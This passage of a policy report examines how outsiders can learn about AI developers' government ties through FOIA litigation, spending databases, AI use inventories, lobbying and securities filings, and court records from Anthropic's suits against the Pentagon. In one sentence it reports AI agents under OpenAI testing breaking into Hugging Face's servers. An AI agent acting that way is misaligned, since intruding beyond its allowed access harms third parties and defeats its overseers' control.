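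The meeting on 4 August is stronger evidence. Officials may show classified information only to people who have a security clearance, a need to know it and a signed secrecy agreement. The government could answer that every company sent someone with a clearance, which is plausible for firms that already do classified work. It could also answer that the companies saw a version without the classified passages. If so, that version should exist, and Protect Democracy's request would cover it.

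The messages to developers raise the same problem. Officials are not allowed to send classified information by ordinary email, so unless the messages went over secure networks, the partners' names were unclassified when officials sent them.

The government's best argument is that disclosure could endanger the partners. A model that is good at finding software flaws is valuable to foreign intelligence services, and hackers could use a list of the organisations with early access to choose their targets. The framework might also describe thresholds taken from the classified tests. Judges give considerable weight to officials' predictions of such harm and rarely overrule them.

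Those are good reasons to black out names and thresholds, but they don't explain why the government withheld all seven pages of the framework. The general order requires officials to mark each portion of a document as classified or unclassified. If someone classified the framework properly, the agencies should already know which paragraphs they could release. Some of those paragraphs very likely repeat Executive Order 14409, which is public.

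ONCD wrote in its letter that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase matches none of the general order's three levels of classification, which cover information whose disclosure could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". The mismatch may just be loose drafting, but Protect Democracy has good reason to ask who classified the framework, when, and at what level. The judge could also read the seven-page framework in private in a few minutes.

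### A cybersecurity law as a secrecy rule

To invoke Exemption 3, the agencies relied on the same 2015 act that supports GOLD EAGLE. The act qualifies as a secrecy statute because it requires agencies to withhold any "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure shared with the Federal Government" and refers explicitly to Exemption 3, as secrecy laws passed since late 2009 must.

The harder part is showing that the framework counts as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a vulnerability or a method of attack. A defensive measure detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability, and is applied to a computer system or the information on it. A procedure for deciding when a developer hands over a model, and which organisations get it next, doesn't look like either.

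This part of the act also does not fit the framework because it protects information that others share with the government. The government wrote the framework itself and showed it to the companies.

The best reply is that the act's definition of a defensive measure includes a "procedure". The framework reportedly requires a secure environment and access logs, and developers may have suggested those safeguards while officials were drafting it. If they did, the agencies could argue that the passages describing the safeguards are defensive measures that companies had shared. A judge might accept that argument for a paragraph or two, but it would be hard to extend it to the definition of a covered model or to the whole text.

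The 28 messages are almost as hard to fit within the act. According to the index, the names came from customer lists that developers had submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. But the act protects only particular kinds of information, even when a company submits it for a good purpose, and a customer's name neither describes a threat nor protects a system from one.

The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it. Even a lapse would not have automatically made these records public, because the act continues to protect information that companies shared under it while it was in force. According to Protect Democracy, the act doesn't specifically mention AI, and commentators have asked whether Congress should extend its protections to AI-assisted information sharing. On the public evidence, Exemption 3 is the government's weakest ground for withholding the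 framework in full.

### Is a finished framework still internal deliberation?

The agencies claimed three privileges under Exemption 5: the deliberative process privilege, which covers advice given before a decision; attorney-client privilege; and the presidential communications privilege, which protects communications between a president and close advisers about presidential decisions.

The government can easily justify withholding the draft executive order because it came before the decision, officials described it as a draft, and it apparently contains legal advice. Protect Democracy could still ask for any purely factual passages and invoke the foreseeable harm rule. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *2025 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Report* (2026) notes that the office confirms in its response letters that it has considered foreseeable harm, but that confirmation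 alone would probably not satisfy a court.

The deliberative process privilege might not protect the framework, because it doesn't normally cover a final policy. FOIA has long required agencies to disclose the rules they actually apply, which courts call "working law". The Supreme Court held in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021) that the test is whether the agency treats a document as its settled position. An official told reporters that the framework was complete. The index also labels the May order as a draft but does not seem to label the framework as one.

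One of the government's two answers to this is that the text wasn't really settled. Yicai reported that people at the 4 August meeting were still discussing whether to meet again to work out details, and that it was unclear whether the framework was fully final. The index describes the record as a Word document, which fits a text that officials were still editing, although many final documents are Word files too. But if a later version exists, the agencies should have searched for it, because Protect Democracy asked for the framework, not a particular draft.

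The other answer is that a voluntary framework binds nobody and so can't be working law. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how the framework operates. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described it to Yicai as a "soft compliance" system in which a company can't realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. If officials use the text to decide who gets a model and when, it is a policy in force even if developers have no legal duty to follow it.

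Sharing the text with companies weakens the claim further, because Exemption 5 is for the government's internal papers. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat outsiders pursuing their own interests as part of an agency. AI developers plainly have their own interests in how the government reviews their models. The government might respond that it wrote the text, still controlled it, and only let the companies read it. That would distinguish *Klamath*, where the outsiders had sent documents to the agency, but it wouldn't explain how the text remained confidential after officials showed it to more than a dozen companies.

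The presidential communications privilege is probably the government's best remaining argument under Exemption 5. It protects entire documents and can cover final versions as well as drafts. It may apply here because the framework carries out a presidential order and the national cyber director advises the president directly. But courts have been reluctant to apply the privilege to policies that circulate widely. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a trial judge in Washington rejected it for an unclassified directive on global development that President Obama had sent around the executive branch, and warned against governing by "secret law". The decision doesn't bind other judges, but its facts are similar to those here, and the White House went further this time by showing the framework's text to people outside the government.

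The agencies also claimed Exemption 4 for the 28 messages. That exemption normally covers customer lists, but the government's own choice of which customers to clear is not a customer list.

### Do the records lose their value within weeks?

Protect Democracy argued for a quick release because a late one would be nearly useless. It said that Congress would soon vote on the 2015 act, that developers release new models every few weeks or months, and that legislators, investors and safety researchers were making decisions without having seen the framework.

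Judges in Washington have accepted this sort of argument before. They have ordered agencies to process requests by a fixed date so that records would come out before a census or an impeachment trial ended, or before part of the Voting Rights Act expired. Each had an end date, after which the public could no longer use the information in the same way.

The vote on the 2015 act looks most like these precedents. Members of Congress did not have the terms of GOLD EAGLE, so they had to decide whether to extend the act's legal protections without knowing how companies were using them. In August the Senate passed a bill to extend the act to 11 December, and the House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill. But repeated short extensions make a late release less damaging, because Congress has the same debate again each time.

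Releasing the records would have come too late to inform California's vote on a bill to create AI standards, unless the bill qualified as an urgency measure. State senator Josh Becker told the court that legislators would soon hold final votes on the bill, and that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". But California's constitution bars the legislature from passing ordinary bills on or after 1 September of an even-numbered year, and Protect Democracy filed its motion on 1 September. Knowing the federal terms might still have helped the state apply a law it had already passed.

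Businesses had a more convincing complaint. Rothrock said his company was choosing which models to build on without knowing whether the government might suspend one of them. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test AI systems for safety, supports reviewing models before release but argued that investors can't price a rule they can't read, even though they can price a burdensome one. Protect Democracy chose these witnesses, and nobody seems to have cross-examined them. Their point is still fair, and it applies most to small companies, which were less likely to be at the White House briefing.

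Safety researchers made a similar argument. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report about six weeks later, on the same day as an independent analysis. Researchers who study such failures could not find out whether the government's reviews test for them.

The claim about new models is true of only some records. A list of trusted partners loses most of its practical value once everyone can use the model. For GPT-5.6, that took only 12 days, if the developer launched it as soon as the administration agreed. The framework stays relevant as long as officials apply it, however many models they review. Protect Democracy partly conceded this in its complaint, which states that the urgency of releasing the framework does not depend on any single date.

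Old lists of partners would also still help reporters check whether officials had been fair. Justin Hendrix, who runs the website Tech Policy Press, told the court that the site wanted to investigate whether the programme had favoured government insiders or benefactors. Reporters could do that with the June messages even a year later, if a judge eventually released the names.

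## Spending databases, AI inventories and company filings

Anyone with a free account can look up how much the Pentagon has committed to OpenAI, whereas Protect Democracy had to sue to learn how long the White House framework was. Federal law requires agencies to publish data on most of their spending. Agencies outside defence and intelligence must also list how they use AI. Companies must report their lobbying, and those that sell shares to the public must describe their business to investors. These disclosures arrive much faster than FOIA records, but each has gaps that affect AI developers in particular.

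### What the award databases record

The main public source is USAspending, a website the government launched in December 2007. For each contract, grant or loan, it lists the recipient, the dates, the amount committed and a short description. A 2014 law added figures for money paid out, according to *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), testimony given to a Senate committee on behalf of GAO.

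The contract figures come from a second system, the Federal Procurement Data System, where contracting staff enter each award and amendment. It used to be open to anyone. In late February 2026, its main site began redirecting visitors to another government system that requires a login and limits automated downloads, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*.

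Agencies normally have to report any contract above the "micro-purchase" limit, which rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025. The government withholds the military's contract data for 90 days so that outsiders can't track operations through purchases, and it leaves out classified contracts. Toh and Ayoub note that defence bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. For the value of the intelligence agencies' main cloud contracts, Toh and Ayoub could cite only reports of tens of billions of dollars.

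USAspending also lacks some unclassified spending. GAO found that 49 of the 152 agencies in the government's consolidated accounts for fiscal year 2022 reported nothing to the site. More than 20 of those were in the executive branch, with net spending of over $5 billion. That is less than 0.1 percent of annual federal spending, so the missing agencies matter less than the kinds of award that the site leaves out.

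For AI developers, the most important awards missing from USAspending are OTAs, the type of agreement the Pentagon used for its 2025 deals. Arkin identified $77.5 billion in OTAs that the Department of Defense had reported to the contract data system for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 but did not appear on USAspending. GAO separately counted $62.9 billion in prototype and production OTAs for the first four of those years, which suggests that USAspending lacks most of them.

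The cause is a disagreement about the law. The 2006 act behind USAspending neither lists OTAs among the awards agencies must report nor excludes them. The White House budget office told GAO that agencies should treat an OTA like the type of funding it most resembles, while the Treasury, which runs the site, thought agencies shouldn't report OTAs at all. GAO suggested that Congress settle the matter. congress.wiki's *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces a bill that would add OTAs to the list. A House committee approved the bill 40 to 0, according to the bill summary *HR-2069-119*.

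### One award from announcement to amendment

OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, number HQ08832590012, shows how much an outsider can learn from award data. HigherGov copies both the official entry and the announcement, so an outsider can compare them there.

| | Announcement, June 2025 | Database entry, last modified 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | $200,000,000 | $1,999,999 |
| Money committed | $1,999,998 | About $2.0 million |
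| Place of work | Mainly the Washington area | Las Vegas |
| End date | July 2026 | 15 June 2027 |
| Subcontracts | Not mentioned | None |

The $200 million is a ceiling, the most the department expects it could spend under the agreement. The $2 million is an obligation, the amount the department had legally committed to OpenAI by March 2026, and equals 1% of the ceiling. News reports usually lead with the ceiling. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) accurately reported that each of the four developers had a contract worth "up to" $200 million, but readers could easily mistake that figure for the price.

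The database has a field for an award's potential value, which should contain the ceiling, but in this entry it contains almost exactly the committed sum. Perhaps the official who filled it in used the same number twice, or perhaps the department records a higher value only when it adds money. Someone who relied on the entry alone would not learn that the department had announced a deal a hundred times larger. The entry also lists the work's location as Las Vegas, although its description says that most of the work will happen around Washington.

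The entry doesn't show OpenAI's move onto classified networks, because an amendment that adds sensitive work but no money looks much like a clerical correction. The database also has no fields for conditions of use. When OpenAI won the award, it said that every use had to be consistent with its own policies (Breaking Defense, 2025), but readers had to wait for the contract itself to see what the parties had agreed.

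HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows that US Cyber Command had obligated the full $3.5 million of its agreement with OpenAI, about 75% more than the Pentagon had committed under its better-known deal with the company, which was announced at $200 million. Poulson found only one earlier discussion of the Cyber Command agreement, a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis firm. The Pentagon's daily contract announcements normally cover only awards above about $7.5 million, so this agreement appeared in the database without a press notice.

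The gap between ceilings and commitments is just as wide for older technology deals. By early 2026 the department had awarded about $1 billion of the $9 billion ceiling on its 2022 cloud contract, according to Toh and Ayoub. Microsoft's headset agreement with the Army had a $21.9 billion ceiling, but GAO counted only $1.7 billion in obligations to the company under all its OTAs from 2021 to 2024. The headset can't have accounted for more than that in those years. Adding up ceilings, as press accounts of military AI often do, therefore gives a poor estimate of government spending, though ceilings are better evidence of what officials had in mind when they signed.

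### Sales under another company's name

A search for a developer's name finds only the awards that list it as the recipient. Anthropic says it has supported American forces since June 2024, more than a year before its own Pentagon award. Toh and Ayoub report that the military gets Anthropic's models through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. The award data would list a payment for that access under Palantir, Amazon or whichever reseller held the contract, and might not mention Claude. OpenAI has since arranged to sell to US government customers through Amazon's cloud too, according to LexisNexis.

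Some of these ties are even less direct. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for technology that directs swarms of drones. One successful team, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines. The prize money would go to that team, and the award data need not show whose model interprets the orders.

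OpenAI also says it is deploying models at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. Private operators run all three for the Energy Department, so a licence that an operator buys would at best appear as a subcontract.

Subcontract data should fill this gap, since companies with large federal contracts must report the subcontracts they award directly. But the rule excludes general supply arrangements that serve many contracts at once, and a cloud provider's deal with an AI developer could easily be one of these. Reporting is also poor where the rule applies. In a review of two research programmes for small businesses, GAO estimated that about 70% of the larger awards had at least one subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of the awards it examined had any such information on USAspending.

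Some of the subcontract data is plainly false. GAO found one record for $1 quintillion and five others larger than the US economy in the relevant year. Security researcher Ronald Lovelace told Poulson that anyone could easily insert fake entries, and had added two $1 subawards to OpenAI to prove it. Lovelace had reported the flaw to an inspector general in mid-2025, but both entries were still public when Poulson wrote about them the following spring. A subaward that names an AI developer is therefore a lead to check with the agency, and the absence of one is very weak evidence that the developer has no subcontracts.

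The same problem affects the groups of companies that share OTA money among their members. About half of the money the Pentagon committed to prototype OTAs between 2021 and 2024 went through such groups, according to GAO.

### Deals that cost almost nothing

In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that federal agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. That price is far below the reporting threshold, so an agency could give the product to its entire staff without creating an entry in the award data.

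A second deal followed in September 2026 for federal, state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) lists the licence fee as zero, instead of the usual $15 per user per month, and usage at half price. An agency with 10,000 users would save $1.8 million a year on licences alone. According to the official notice, the discounted prices will remain stable for more than two years.

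In such deals, spending is almost an inverse measure of how close the tie is, because the company gives up revenue and gains many government users, who may find it hard to switch when the discount ends. These discounts aren't necessarily sinister, since software companies offer cheap trials to all sorts of customers and taxpayers do save money. But a journalist who ranked developers by federal revenue would place the most generous one near the bottom. The number of active accounts and the price after the discount would be better measures, but agencies don't have to publish the first, and the second may be in terms available only through a FOIA request.

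### Lists of how agencies use AI

AI use inventories are organized by task rather than by purchase, so they can include a tool that cost nothing. A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law require federal agencies to compile them. An April 2025 White House budget office memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to update their inventories at least once a year and publish them. The entries describe what each system is for and what stage it has reached, and often whether a vendor supplied it.

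The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish individual uses of AI. Other agencies may leave out uses they can't lawfully disclose, such as sensitive law enforcement work. These exceptions cover most of the ties that have caused controversy. Toh and Ayoub write that the military's inventories are secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects in 2023.

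The civilian inventories sometimes name developers. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, includes Google's Veo 3 and Adobe's Firefly, which are used to make and edit images and videos for the public, and Microsoft's Copilot, which is used to draft documents. It lists Palantir as a supplier of software that sorts tips sent to the immigration enforcement agency. The award data would probably not have shown any of these uses, because an agency can buy such tools as part of a much larger software licence.

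Agencies compile their AI inventories themselves, and earlier editions had many mistakes. In December 2023, GAO reported that 15 of the 20 agencies whose inventories it examined had incomplete or inaccurate entries. An inventory is good evidence that an agency uses a product but weak evidence of how much the agency relies on it, because a single entry may cover a pilot with ten users or a chatbot that the whole department uses every day. A developer's absence from an inventory proves little, since many suppliers build their products on another company's model.

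### What lobbying reports leave out

Companies that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports with Congress under a 1995 law. The reports give the amount spent, the issues, the lobbyists' names and the agencies they contacted, but not the officials they met or what they asked for. A company could report lobbying the Department of Defense about "artificial intelligence procurement" whether it wanted a contract or a looser safety rule.

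Toh and Ayoub use the reports to compare two newer military suppliers with two established ones. In 2025 Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying, about double its 2020 spending, and the drone maker Anduril spent $1.7 million, about triple. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million and RTX $10.6 million. But Lockheed took in $76 billion from defence contracts that year and Palantir only $903 million, so Palantir spent roughly thirty times as much on lobbying for each dollar of defence revenue. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Palantir also sells to many other agencies and to businesses, and may lobby about those sales too.

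Much of developers' influence never appears in lobbying reports. The law counts someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, which excludes most chief executives. Talks with lower-ranking officials, such as the staff who negotiate contracts, generally don't count as lobbying. In 2025 the Army made executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit that advises it on AI strategy. Lobbying reports won't include the advice they give as officers. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies.

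### What Anthropic told investors

Securities filings contain a company's own account of how much the government matters to it, which government sources rarely provide. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its main risks and important legal disputes, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, carries the standard notice that the securities regulator has not checked its accuracy or adequacy, so the threat of lawsuits is the main safeguard.

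Contracts with government agencies make up less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026), which cites Reuters' reading of the prospectus before it became public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. One percent of that half-year revenue would be $163 million, so Anthropic's government contracts could still be large compared with the few million dollars that the award data show for OpenAI. The phrase "government agency contracts" may also leave out what Anthropic earns when the government uses Claude through Palantir or Amazon.

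Anthropic's exposure to government decisions is much greater. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, lists events that the prospectus cites, including the president's February order to federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation and the June export restrictions. The company told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the first two.

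According to the prospectus, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied with the export restrictions. The government has not published the directive, so this is probably the most reliable account of its effect so far, though it gives only one side.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic warns, for example, that the Pentagon dispute could lead commercial customers to delay purchases or demand extra contract protections, whoever wins in court. Lawyers write these passages to cover anything that might go wrong, and a company that later loses money can point to them in its defence. They are good evidence that events such as the dispute happened and that Anthropic considers them important, but they don't show how likely the losses are.

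Filings like this exist only for companies that sell securities to the public, and they have to include only important facts. Google's parent, Alphabet, has filed annual reports for years, but it doesn't have to mention a $200 million agreement because the amount is too small. Accounting rules generally require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, and the whole federal government counts as one customer. The government provides far less than 10% of Anthropic's revenue.

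### Putting the sources together

| Source | What it can establish alone | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Award databases | That an agency committed money to a named recipient | The terms, the work done, or whose model a reseller supplied |
| AI use inventories | That a civilian agency reports using AI for a task | Cost, scale, or military use |
| Lobbying reports | How much a company spent, on what topics and with which agencies | What it asked for and whether it succeeded |
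| Securities filings | What the company tells investors about its government business | The government's side, or details too small to affect investors |

Each source shows a different part of Anthropic's work for the military. The award data show a direct agreement from July 2025. Only the company's own statement dates its military work to 2024, and only reporting on Palantir and Amazon explains how the models reached classified systems without an earlier award to Anthropic. According to the prospectus, the money hardly mattered to the company.

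In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since their dispute began, Fortune (2026) reported. It isn't clear what the department counts as a workflow, and it had an interest in appearing independent of Anthropic. Still, to move that much, it must have been using Claude for most of its AI workflows, even though Anthropic earned less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts. Neither the award data nor the prospectus alone would have shown this reliance.

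Public data can also make a FOIA request more precise. To find out what Cyber Command bought from OpenAI, a requester could use the database entry to ask for agreement HB00012690001 and its statement of work.

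## Documents that emerge through lawsuits

A company in a legal dispute with the government can make documents public much faster than a reporter with a FOIA request. Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026 over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. By the end of August, the public court file included its chief executive's emails with the Pentagon's negotiator (all less than nine months old), the memo justifying the decision, and messages in which officials across the government told staff to stop using Claude.

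Lawsuits produce documents by several routes, each with its own rules on who may see them.

| Route | Who sees the material first | When the public sees it | What a court order can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: documents and testimony that each side must give the other | The parties and their lawyers | Only if a party files it, shows it in court or is free to publish it | A protective order can forbid the parties to share it |
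| Administrative record: the file on which an agency based its decision | The judge and the parties | When a party files it publicly, often only in part | A seal can cover classified or commercial pages |
| Sworn declarations | The judge and the parties | Normally on filing | A seal can cover some or all of the text |
| Exhibits filed with a motion or shown at trial | The judge and the parties | On filing, or when a lawyer shows them in open court | A seal can hide a filed exhibit, but judges rarely close a courtroom |

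Discovery covers the most material. Each side can demand anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, isn't privileged and is worth the expense of producing. That includes a company's internal messages, which FOIA doesn't cover unless an agency has a copy. But lawyers file only a small part of this material with the court. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a judge could forbid a newspaper to publish information it had obtained only through discovery in a case against it. The Intercept could face the same restriction in its copyright suit against OpenAI, even if it found something newsworthy about the Pentagon. A court order can also block a FOIA request, because an agency doesn't "improperly" withhold a record that a judge has forbidden it to release.

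Plaintiffs who challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act usually get no discovery. The judge reviews the administrative record, which the agency compiles and which generally leaves out its internal deliberations. A judge may go beyond the record in a few situations, such as when the plaintiff shows that the agency acted in bad faith.

A declaration is a written statement that a witness signs under penalty of perjury. Lawyers usually help write it, so it is better evidence of what a party will swear to than of what anyone thought at the time. Federal courts post declarations and other filings on PACER, a website that charges fees. A free archive called RECAP has copies of many of them.

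### Anthropic's two suits

Anthropic filed two cases because the Department of Defense had relied on two procurement laws. It filed one in the federal trial court in San Francisco and the other, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in the D.C. Circuit. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) summarises the five counts of the California complaint, in which Anthropic also accused the government of punishing it for its opinions and cancelling contracts without proper procedure.

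| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Preliminary injunction against the designation and the related orders |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refusal to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| 27 August | California | Final judgment, mostly for Anthropic |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Judgment for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case without a trial. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that the government retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, gave it no fair chance to respond, and misused a law aimed at saboteurs. Lin rejected a claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action or had not taken part.

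The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the Pentagon's fears. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the April order, in which the judges traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. According to Krumins and Ligon, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

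Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists that appeal as still open in October. It mentions no separate appeal of the August judgment, though the government's usual 60 days to file one would have run until late October.

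### What the emails and declarations showed about the talks

The Intercept's FOIA suit produced the Pentagon's signed contracts with the developers, but little of the negotiations. The Anthropic record includes emails and draft contract terms that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026.

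The talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, had begun that autumn. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to Lin's order, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in mass surveillance. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

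A declaration by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, describes the 24 February meeting at which Hegseth gave the company its ultimatum. The emails don't cover the meeting, and the government did not dispute her account. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about Claude being insecure. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms or be designated a supply-chain risk. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and compelled it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

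The government's declarations added its account of the negotiations. Michael swore that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He cited this to explain why his memo had accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The memo's phrase describes a broader role than an offer to consider exceptions, which would give the company a say only in uses that the contract otherwise prohibited. The difference might matter little, however, to a commander who needed an exception quickly.

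### What the documents suggest about motive

The department's whole written case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who was also its negotiator. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. The memo is dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced on social media that he was ordering the designation. It lists technical dangers, such as hidden "backdoors", but also describes the risk as growing because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic did not see the memo until after it had sued.

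The administrative record omitted the most awkward document for the government, an email Michael sent Amodei on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Michael wrote of the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic had its own copy and filed it as an exhibit. Lin admitted it under the bad-faith exception as further evidence that the official reasons were a pretext, though she said she would have reached the same conclusion without it. A requester who asked only for the file behind the designation would not have received this email.

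The email is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. A signed contract gives little protection against a supplier willing to secretly tamper with its model, and the government's lawyers said their concern existed regardless of the department's contractual rights. But the email doesn't prove that the department wanted to punish speech. Officials could have used the designation as leverage to get better terms, and the government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if Anthropic's public statements had been the real problem.

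The sworn statements changed too. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it couldn't reach a model once the department had installed it, his second declaration discussed only the risk from future updates. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". In the D.C. case, government lawyers sent a letter on 12 May updating statements in their brief and a declaration, according to the docket that Krumins and Ligon reproduce. FOIA requesters seldom see an official's explanation tested and revised like this.

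The documents show what officials wrote and when, but whether the officials believed it has to be inferred. The two federal courts looked at the same events and drew different inferences. They applied different statutes, but both judged whether the department had a reasonable basis for distrusting Anthropic.

### Other ties that came out along the way

Some of the most useful disclosures had little to do with who should win. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, described the company's government work in a declaration to show that it was no threat. Lin's order draws on it for several facts that the contracts and award data don't show:

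- The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process.
- Since March 2025 the military had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms.
- By January 2026 the usage policy for that work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence.
- Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and can't block a use it has prohibited.

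The last of these helps explain why Amodei didn't know whether Claude had been used in a particular airstrike. It also means Anthropic's two bans were only contractual promises. The government did not contest this evidence, but it came from an interested party, and nobody cross-examined Ramasamy in front of a jury.

The administrative record also contained messages from civilian agencies. In a State Department message, staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. Subcontracting ties are hard to find in spending databases, which often omit them.

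Anthropic's prospectus put government contracts at less than 1% of revenue. In a court declaration, however, the company said the designation and related bans could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company seeking an injunction has good reason to estimate high, but the figures are compatible because the prospectus counted sales to agencies, while the declaration included private firms that also work for the military.

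Very little seems to have stayed under seal. Lin noted that the government filed the entire administrative record publicly, and the D.C. docket lists a four-volume public appendix with no sealed volume. Most of what remains unknown is information that neither side submitted. For example, Michael accused an Anthropic executive of questioning how the military had used Claude in an operation, but the record does not name the executive or show whether the concern was legal, moral or technical. The record also includes a press report of a leaked memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon "safety theater". The report is dated the day after the designation, so the report can't have been a reason for that decision.

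### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has made many of the company's early emails public, but few of the best-known ones concern government. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning a promise to run it as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. The emails his lawyers filed in 2024 are mainly about money, control and competition with Google.

One partial exception is a message from May 2015, before OpenAI existed, in which Sam Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk. He added that the project would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. The message is evidence of what a founder told a prospective backer about regulation, but not of any arrangement with an agency.

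Musk's lawyers could use his suit against OpenAI to obtain the company's internal files, but they needed evidence about promises between the founders. A Pentagon contract would have helped them only if it showed that OpenAI had broken one of those promises.

### Why outsiders can rarely use this route

A reporter who wants OpenAI's internal messages about the Pentagon can't simply sue for them. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Being curious about a contract or paying the taxes that fund it isn't enough. FOIA is unusual because an agency's refusal to provide records is itself an injury that the requester can sue over.

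Even someone with standing to sue can demand only relevant material. An author suing a developer over copyright can ask what books it copied, but probably not what it told the National Security Agency. Parties to a private lawsuit also can't easily get documents or testimony from the government, because federal agencies have rules that forbid employees to provide either without permission, and courts generally enforce those rules.

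In cases against the government, judges are reluctant to let lawyers question senior officials. In 2018 the Supreme Court blocked lawyers from questioning Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross under oath in a dispute over the census, although it later found that his official explanation had been contrived. Constitutional claims give challengers somewhat more access to evidence. As Lin noted, courts in the Ninth Circuit typically permit discovery on such claims when they differ meaningfully from the claims about agency procedure. This is one reason a company might plead retaliation as well as a faulty decision.

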